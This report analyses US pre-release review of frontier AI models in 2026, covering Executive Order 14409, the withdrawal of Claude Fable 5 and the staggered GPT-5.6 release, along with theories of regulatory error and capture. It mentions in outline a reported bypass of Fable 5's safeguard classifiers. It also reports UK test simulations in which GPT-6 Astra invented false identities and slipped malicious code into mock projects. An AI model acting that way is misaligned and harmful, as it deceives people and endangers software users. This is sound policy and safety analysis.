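# Government approval of AI models before release: the risks of delay, rubber-stamping, capture and inconsistency

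## What would federal approval of AI models be, and how close is the United States to it?

Government approval of AI models before release would mean that a company could not offer a new model to the public until a government agency had examined and approved it. No US law requires this. Federal officials test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since the spring of 2026, officials, legislators and companies have argued over whether to make this testing compulsory and whether to let the government block a release. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, traces the current round of debate to April 2026, when Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced its Mythos model and the cybersecurity dangers it posed.

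The argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, explaining a contract and planning a chemistry experiment. A model at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it now, so a rule that defines the frontier by a fixed numerical threshold will cover the wrong models a year or two later. The Center for American Progress also uses a standard that changes over time, referring to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models."

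Pre-release testing is the examination of a model by government or outside testers before the developer offers it to the public. Testers typically try to find out what the model can do in dangerous fields, such as breaking into computer networks, and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures around a model, such as refusal training and filters, that aim to block dangerous uses. Testing of this kind can take place with or without any power to stop the release, and a good deal of the confusion in the debate comes from leaving that open. At least four arrangements go by names like "vetting" or "an FDA for AI":

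- Voluntary testing: the developer chooses whether to hand the model over, and may release it whatever the testers find.
- Mandatory testing: the developer must hand the model over, but a bad result has no automatic consequence. The government learns something and the developer still decides.
- Mandatory testing with a published result: the developer still decides, but customers, insurers, courts and rivals can read the findings and act on them.
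- Testing with a power to refuse: the developer may not release the model until the government agrees.

An arrangement counts as approval here only if the government can refuse to let a model be released. Cars in the United States are regulated without such a step. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. But American carmakers certify their own cars against those standards and don't need federal approval before selling a new model.

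A company may also treat a voluntary request as an order if it sells to the government or fears some other use of federal power against it. An approval step that exists in practice but is not required by law is de facto licensing. Identifying it takes evidence of how officials and companies behave, because the legal text will not show it.

Two American agencies are the usual templates for approving AI models before release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company runs the laboratory work and human trials, and FDA reviewers judge whether the results show that the drug works for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft type, the manufacturer's system for building copies of it, and the airworthiness of each individual aircraft. The FAA authorizes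 company employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, a practice known as delegation. Congress gave both agencies the power to refuse approval, and both apply written standards. The United States has no statute giving an agency that power over frontier models, and no agreed standard that a model would have to meet.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Federal testing of frontier models began under President Biden. An executive order of October 2023 led to the creation of the AI Safety Institute, a small unit in the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 the institute signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each company would give NIST access to its major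 new models before and after public release. The report also notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public what the tests found and did not cover the other frontier companies.

President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. Later that year the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and many expected it to shift from safety toward speeding up the industry. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, its staff kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In May 2026 the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow evaluation before and after release, as well as related research. The Commerce Department also renegotiated the two agreements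 from 2024, bringing the number of major American developers in voluntary testing to five.

The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as a Commerce Department unit with a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. It is tiny for a potential approval agency, with a budget that ABC News puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. By November the center had stopped publishing its research and some of its officials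 were informally reporting to the White House, which has raised doubts about its independence.

The comparison with drug approval came from inside the administration. Axios noted that the Commerce Department announced the new agreements a day after reports that the White House was considering preclearance of new models. That same month, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, publicly compared the review he had in mind to the FDA's review of new drugs. Taken literally, this would mean the government could test a model and refuse to approve it. White House officials later denied that they wanted an "FDA for AI," and the documents mostly support their denials. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House pulled a draft executive order on May 21, after Trump reportedly worried that it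 would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. That draft reportedly asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The order Trump signed twelve days later shortened that period to 30 days.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government and private computer networks. Section 3, the part that bears on approval, gave a group of officials 60 days to set up a test and a framework for using it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses the center that already tests models,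 has only a consulting role.

Section 3(a) calls for classified tests to measure "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." This label is narrower than the ordinary term "frontier model." As written, it would exclude a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others from the military. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company has no guarantee of learning what the threshold is.

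Section 3(b) sets out the voluntary framework, which has three parts. The first lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered frontier model.

Under the second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days," subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. This period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners," although press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before release. The government gets access first, then the partners, then the public, so the government may well have a model more than 30 days before ordinary users do. The text sets no minimum period, so giving the government access for three days would fit its terms.

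Under the third part, the developer and the government jointly choose those trusted partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as the example. If a new model is very good at finding holes in software, a bank or a power company would like to use it on its own systems before criminals can. This clause shows that the framework is meant to give defenders a head start. The framework doesn't set a standard that a model has to meet, require a pass-or-fail finding, or impose any consequence for a model that alarms the testers, all of which an approval step needs.

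Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The intent is clear, but the legal effect is modest because the disclaimer withholds authority without prohibiting anything. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and an agency could still use its powers under another statute against a particular model. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced to wait for permission could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer. Such pressure is plausible. Five weeks after the signing, the Congressional Research Service already listed the administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities among its other approaches. Whether the voluntary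 scheme has become de facto licensing depends on such conduct, especially the government's dealings over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### The framework and the September accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. The officials then finished it by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still had not published the framework, and there is no sign of a release between then and early December.

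Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended or heard about the White House briefings. Drawing on their accounts, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." This sounds broader and vaguer than the cyber threshold in the order, and outsiders can't tell how the two fit together without seeing the text. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because a developer who discovers a serious problem can withdraw a closed model but can't recall a downloaded one. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with logs of who used it, and officials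 from several parts of the administration would review it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

In late September the administration moved further from requiring approval. On September 29 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day that the government would not limit AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The vice president also advocated working with the companies over regulating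 them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But because the steps are audits of a company's controls, a law that made them compulsory would still not require anyone's permission to release a model.

Formally, the United States has voluntary testing by a small agency and a voluntary, unpublished scheme for early access. It has no mandatory testing or approval step. Bills in Congress would make some testing mandatory, but none has become law.

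### Why some want an approval step and others fear one

Supporters of approval argue that developers don't bear all the consequences of their mistakes. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that a race between developers is driving unsafe decisions, with the American people bearing the consequences. He was arguing for liability and regulation in general, but the same reasoning supports approval before release. A company that gains from being first and pays for only part of the damage will release too early, and an outside agency with a veto does not share that incentive. Voluntary testing also fails if a major developer declines to take part, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Supporters also point to recent events. By early August 2026, Meta had become the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI,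 to disclose that one of its models had broken into another organization's systems (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). This is good evidence that the models are dangerous but weaker evidence for approval before release, because Meta's model did it during safety testing, before there was a release to approve.

The objections are more varied, and the critics do not all want the same thing. Concern about delay has already changed policy, if Trump's reported worry about China is what stopped the May draft. Others expect the opposite failure, a rubber stamp, in which approval is so routine that it screens out almost nothing. Another fear is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Some critics of CAISSI's new reporting line worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, according to an Associated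 Press story carried by ABC News. The same critics worry that a White House with influence over approvals could use them to favor its friends and punish its opponents. Others object to inconsistency. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will never see the reasoning behind the framework's outcomes, and without that reasoning a company cannot tell whether a rival with a similar model was treated more leniently. The tests may also be too weak to support a decision, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review period may be too short to identify the risks. Critics often raise delay and rubber-stamping together, although they involve different errors. An agency makes a false refusal when it stops or delays a product it should have allowed, and a false approval when it allows a product it should have stopped.

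## What happened when the government reviewed frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the federal government held back the newest models of two American companies, although it had no licensing law and its voluntary framework did not yet exist. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had cleared. Fable 5 came back on July 1, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9.

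### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trust between Anthropic and the security agencies was already low. In April the company had decided that its first Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release. It instead shared the model through Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts how the list of partners grew from 12 American companies. In the spring Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. So officials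 were worried about who could get access to this technology before they learned of a hole in Fable's safeguards.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards and was available to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the release several times and heard no objection. Fable 5 had therefore gone through some form of pre-release testing, but the finding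 that led the government to act came from a private company after the release.

That company was Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

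Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat that they did not describe, according to an Anthropic source. Anthropic answered that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The letter did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so both models were offline for everyone by about 10 p.m. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, the order also affected the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos.

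Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter also relied on the "deemed export" doctrine, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so an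 export rule could apply to a Canadian engineer working at Anthropic's offices.

Lawyers doubted that these powers extend that far. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the server and the user receives only the answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed it already had. The military-intelligence regulation also names particular countries, while his letter covered every foreign national.

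Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model could amount to a transfer of the technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, slowly and badly, yet the regulations don't treat handing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but didn't give up the theory behind them.

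By then the two sides had been negotiating for more than two weeks. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the first talks ended by Tuesday without agreement. On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, about 100 by Nextgov's count, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but releasing it first makes sense if officials cared mostly about who held the model, because they can check 100 known users but not the whole public.

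On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could bring the controls back if the company did not meet these commitments. He and Anthropic announced the outcome on X. In his post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick described two weeks of work with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5."

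Users got back a slightly different product. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests that look like help with hacking. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had deliberately set these filters to catch many harmless requests, to be safe. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained an improved filter that blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's post doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies them. Counting only the days lost to the review leaves out its effect on programmers whose harmless requests are sent to Opus 4.8.

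### The government's reasons

Anthropic maintains that the order was a mistake. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that weaker models already available, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its much weaker Haiku 4.5. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 only kept from attackers what they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, having just lost its two best products for more than two weeks, and the government has published no test results to compare with Anthropic's.

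Some outsiders took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that they argued the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good." Moussouris's opinion counts for more on what Amazon had found, because she had read the report.

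Officials gave different reasons for the controls at different times. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, but he didn't say how. Unnamed officials focused more on Anthropic's attitude. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers shared Amazon's concern about the safeguards. The administration was also feuding with Anthropic over military use of its models, which led some observers to suspect retaliation.

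Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the fullest explanation of the order by a named official when he testified at a House hearing in July. He told the committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that assessing models was the job of the department's testing center, which was then called CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, though the law does not require them to review a letter of this kind.

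Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with the only report of what CAISI thought. Anthropic writes that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." But Anthropic was paraphrasing, and it didn't specify when the tests took place. CAISI may also have judged the safeguards strong overall while the NSA worried about one hole in them, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the assessments.

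A better case for the order, however serious Amazon's finding was, is that the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without them. A cautious official might therefore want the model offline at the first credible report of a way around the safeguards, before anyone knew how serious the problem was. Anthropic replies that no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can get around, so a rule of this kind would stop every release in the industry.

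Anthropic believes the bypass only let users do routine defensive work that the filters block as a precaution. Officials told the company that it unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they have published no evidence. On the public record, the order looks like a false refusal, though classified evidence could change that. The first day or two of the suspension are easier to defend than the next two weeks.

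### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* says the request to limit the release came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director. Lutnick also spoke to Altman on June 24 because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder, citing The Information, describes a blunter call in which Lutnick warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

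On Friday, June 26, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 companies. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent company names to the government, which gave feedback. Officials invoked no legal power, and they hardly needed to, because a two-week-old export order against Anthropic was still keeping Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default."

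An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own assessment was milder. On its own scale, it rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the browser engines Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. The two judgments are compatible because officials were comparing the model with Mythos, while OpenAI was applying its own threshold. The classified federal threshold that should have settled the matter was not due until August.

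CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light." OpenAI announced the general release of all three versions that night and released them on Thursday, July 9. Altman said afterward that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took part, and that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Fortune (2026) notes that Altman did not give details of the changes. They could have been substantial new safeguards or small adjustments.

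The preview lasted 13 days, but the government did not cause all of that delay. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the wide launch. Some of this testing might have taken place before any general release, regardless of what officials had asked for.

No official announced a decision. When Axios reported the green light, a White House official denied that there had been one, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies." This is correct as a description of the law, but it fits badly with what other officials said and did that summer. A week earlier, Lutnick had written of working to "approve" Fable 5. In June, an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.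 In July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order.

The United States had de facto licensing for models of roughly Mythos's strength in June and July 2026, because a company that faces a penalty for leaving a voluntary process is required to follow it. OpenAI's description of its own case as voluntary is weak evidence against this, since a company in its position had good reason to describe it that way.

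### Later releases and the dispute over who tests first

The public record is much thinner after July. The known delay to OpenAI's next big release, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's own decision. OpenAI paused the model about a month before launch because it had triggered the company's safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI then added safety tests and gave Astra the "critical" hacking rating that GPT-5.6 had not reached. It released the model on September 3 to a limited set of organizations, and over the following days to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* mentions no government review. The government may have reviewed Astra quietly, but it is just as possible that there was no review. If there was none, a model that OpenAI itself rated as more dangerous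 faced less federal scrutiny than its predecessor.

The British government did test Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, includes evaluations by AISI. Later that month, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in these simulations the model had invented false identities and slipped malicious code into mock open-source projects. The tests touched no real systems. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had pulled another release around the same time, probably delaying GPT-6.1.

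On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's AISI had usually tested such models before release. But according to Politico reporting described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time within a month.

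If the official was right about the policy, US agencies must have tested Astra before the British did, since AISI's results were in the documents OpenAI published at launch. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official suggested. Either way, the request did not stop the three models from going on sale, and it is unclear from Kelly's account whether US testers had finished by then. A government may reasonably want to learn first what its own companies' models can do, but this means that a second set of testers, with a far larger budget, starts late.

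Officials also seem to have kept a say over early access. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's sources said the government must approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program. The White House again called participation voluntary. The Center for AI Safety notes that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. A smooth review of a later model, such as Google's Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, could therefore leave no public record, and the lack of one would be weak evidence that no review took place.

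| Model | Days held | Legal basis | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 under export controls (June 12–30); access returned July 1 | Export controls, through an "is informed" letter | Possible diversion to foreign military intelligence; a reported way around the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 14 for about 100 approved organizations; 18 until the controls ended | Same letter | Same |
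| GPT-5.6 | 13 in limited preview (June 26–July 9) | None; a White House request | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| GPT-6 Astra | No known government hold; OpenAI paused it about a month before launch | None | Hacking ability near the top of OpenAI's own scale |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | No known delay to public release; UK testers had to wait | None; a White House request | US agencies should test American models first |

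The government clearly held back models only twice. The same few officials handled both cases within a month, both concerned hacking, and both came before the framework existed. These cases show that Washington can stop a release without a licensing law, but they can't show how long a typical review would take. They also can't show how often reviewers would be wrong, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days.

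## Why might the same agency be too strict in one case and too lax in another?

Federal officials were very strict with Fable 5 and may not have reviewed GPT-6 Astra at all. They may have had good reasons both times. But an agency with the same staff and tests can also be too strict in one case and too lax in another, because its decisions depend partly on what it stands to lose from each kind of error.

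Drug regulation has a standard example of both false approval and false refusal. In September 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist blamed the drug for 27,000 to 55,000 deaths, which would make its approval a disastrous error. The usual example of a false refusal is the delayed approval of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic estimated that the delay led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year. In 2007 the political scientists Carpenter and Ting recounted both cases in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* and warned that the beta-blocker estimate was not based on a rigorous statistical method. The harm from a false refusal is hard to measure because it depends on how many people the absent drug would have saved.

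The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, an opinion piece from a free-market advocacy group, argues that this imbalance pushes regulators toward delay. It quotes former FDA commissioner Frank Young, who called the agency "a slow-moving target that bleeds profusely when hit."

But sometimes the public sees the false refusal more clearly. Patients' groups campaign for faster approvals, and some influence the FDA more than others. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), Carpenter said that the agency took longer over asthma drugs than arthritis drugs, although asthma killed more people. Arthritis patients were older, richer and more politically active. With AI, too, the false refusal may well be the more visible error. Fable 5 already had users when it became unavailable, and security experts protested in public. A company that is hacked,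 by contrast, may never learn which model the attacker used.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency reviews 100 AI models, 5 of which are dangerous. Its test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. The other 86.5 models pass, including 1 dangerous one, so a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous.

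Whether to hold a model depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *R* the cost of a false refusal and *A* the cost of a false approval. Holding the model costs (1 − *p*) × *R* on average, and releasing it costs *p* × *A*. Holding is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*).

The table applies this rule to three agencies that use the same test.

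| Agency | *R* | *A* | Threshold | Decision | Safe models held | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the harm to the public | 5 | 50 | 9% | Holds flagged models | 9.5 | 1 |
| Fears scandal | 5 | 500 | 1% | Holds everything | 95 | 0 |
| Fears blame for delay | 50 | 50 | 50% | Passes everything | 0 | 5 |

If the true losses to the public are 5 and 50, the first agency's errors add up to a loss of 97.5. Holding everything would bring a loss of 475, and passing everything a loss of 250. The third agency is a rubber stamp, although its test is just as good as the first agency's.

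With these numbers, the test affects the decision only if the agency treats a false approval as between about 2.4 and 85.5 times as bad as a false refusal. Outside that range, the agency makes the same decision whatever the result. A better test widens the range. If the test flagged 95% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones, the limits would be 0.4 and about 370, and all three agencies would hold only the flagged models. Spending on better tests therefore also gives some protection against an agency with bad incentives.

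An agency's decisions also depend on the share of models that are dangerous. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. This is below the first agency's threshold of 9%, so even an agency that weighed the harms correctly would approve every model. Approving every model therefore doesn't prove that an agency is lazy or corrupt.

### Where the agency's priorities come from

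The best-known theory is that the regulated industry sets the rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry." Companies want the state's power to coerce, which they lack themselves. They could ask for cash, but new firms would enter the industry to claim a share, so established firms prefer rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since it was created in 1938. Voters put up little resistance because each loses only a small amount and doesn't have much reason to study the issue.

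An agency of this kind treats a false refusal as a serious error when the model belongs to an established company and as a minor one when it belongs to a newcomer, so it would be lax with the established company and strict with the newcomer.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railroads ran shorter hauls and so competed with trucks more directly. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest that safety could explain this pattern, because thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They add that Congress and the agencies deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade or so of his article, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators. The economist Sam Peltzman later gave a less absolute version of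 the theory. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still hurt competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that large firms can benefit even when nobody has captured the regulator. The agency in his model cares about its reputation for protecting the public. It treats approval as irreversible because a later recall doesn't repair the damage to that reputation, since observers conclude that the agency should never have approved the product. The agency therefore benefits from waiting, because it can learn more before it approves anything.

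Carpenter writes the agency's remaining uncertainty about a product's danger, after a review of length *t*, as

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²),

where *s* is the uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the trial results are. Each extra month teaches the agency less than the month before. If the first year of review halves the uncertainty, halving it again takes two more years. The agency approves when its estimate of the danger falls below a bar. The bar equals the benefit of approving, adjusted for time, minus an allowance for what the agency might still learn. It is strictest early in the review and loosens as *S* shrinks. An agency following this rule will sometimes hold a product whose expected benefits already exceed its expected harms, and an outsider comparing only benefits and harms would call that too strict.

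A company that has submitted many products has an advantage because the agency starts with less uncertainty about it. Carpenter finds that a company can keep this advantage even if its safety record is somewhat below the industry average. Agencies can also approve early treatments for a disease faster than later, better ones, because patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment. Faster approvals for large firms are therefore weak evidence of capture. A fairer check would compare large and small firms that had made the same number of earlier applications. If the difference in approval times disappeared, familiarity would be the more likely cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the Commerce Department's testers since 2024, so they would probably benefit from this familiarity more than a new developer would.

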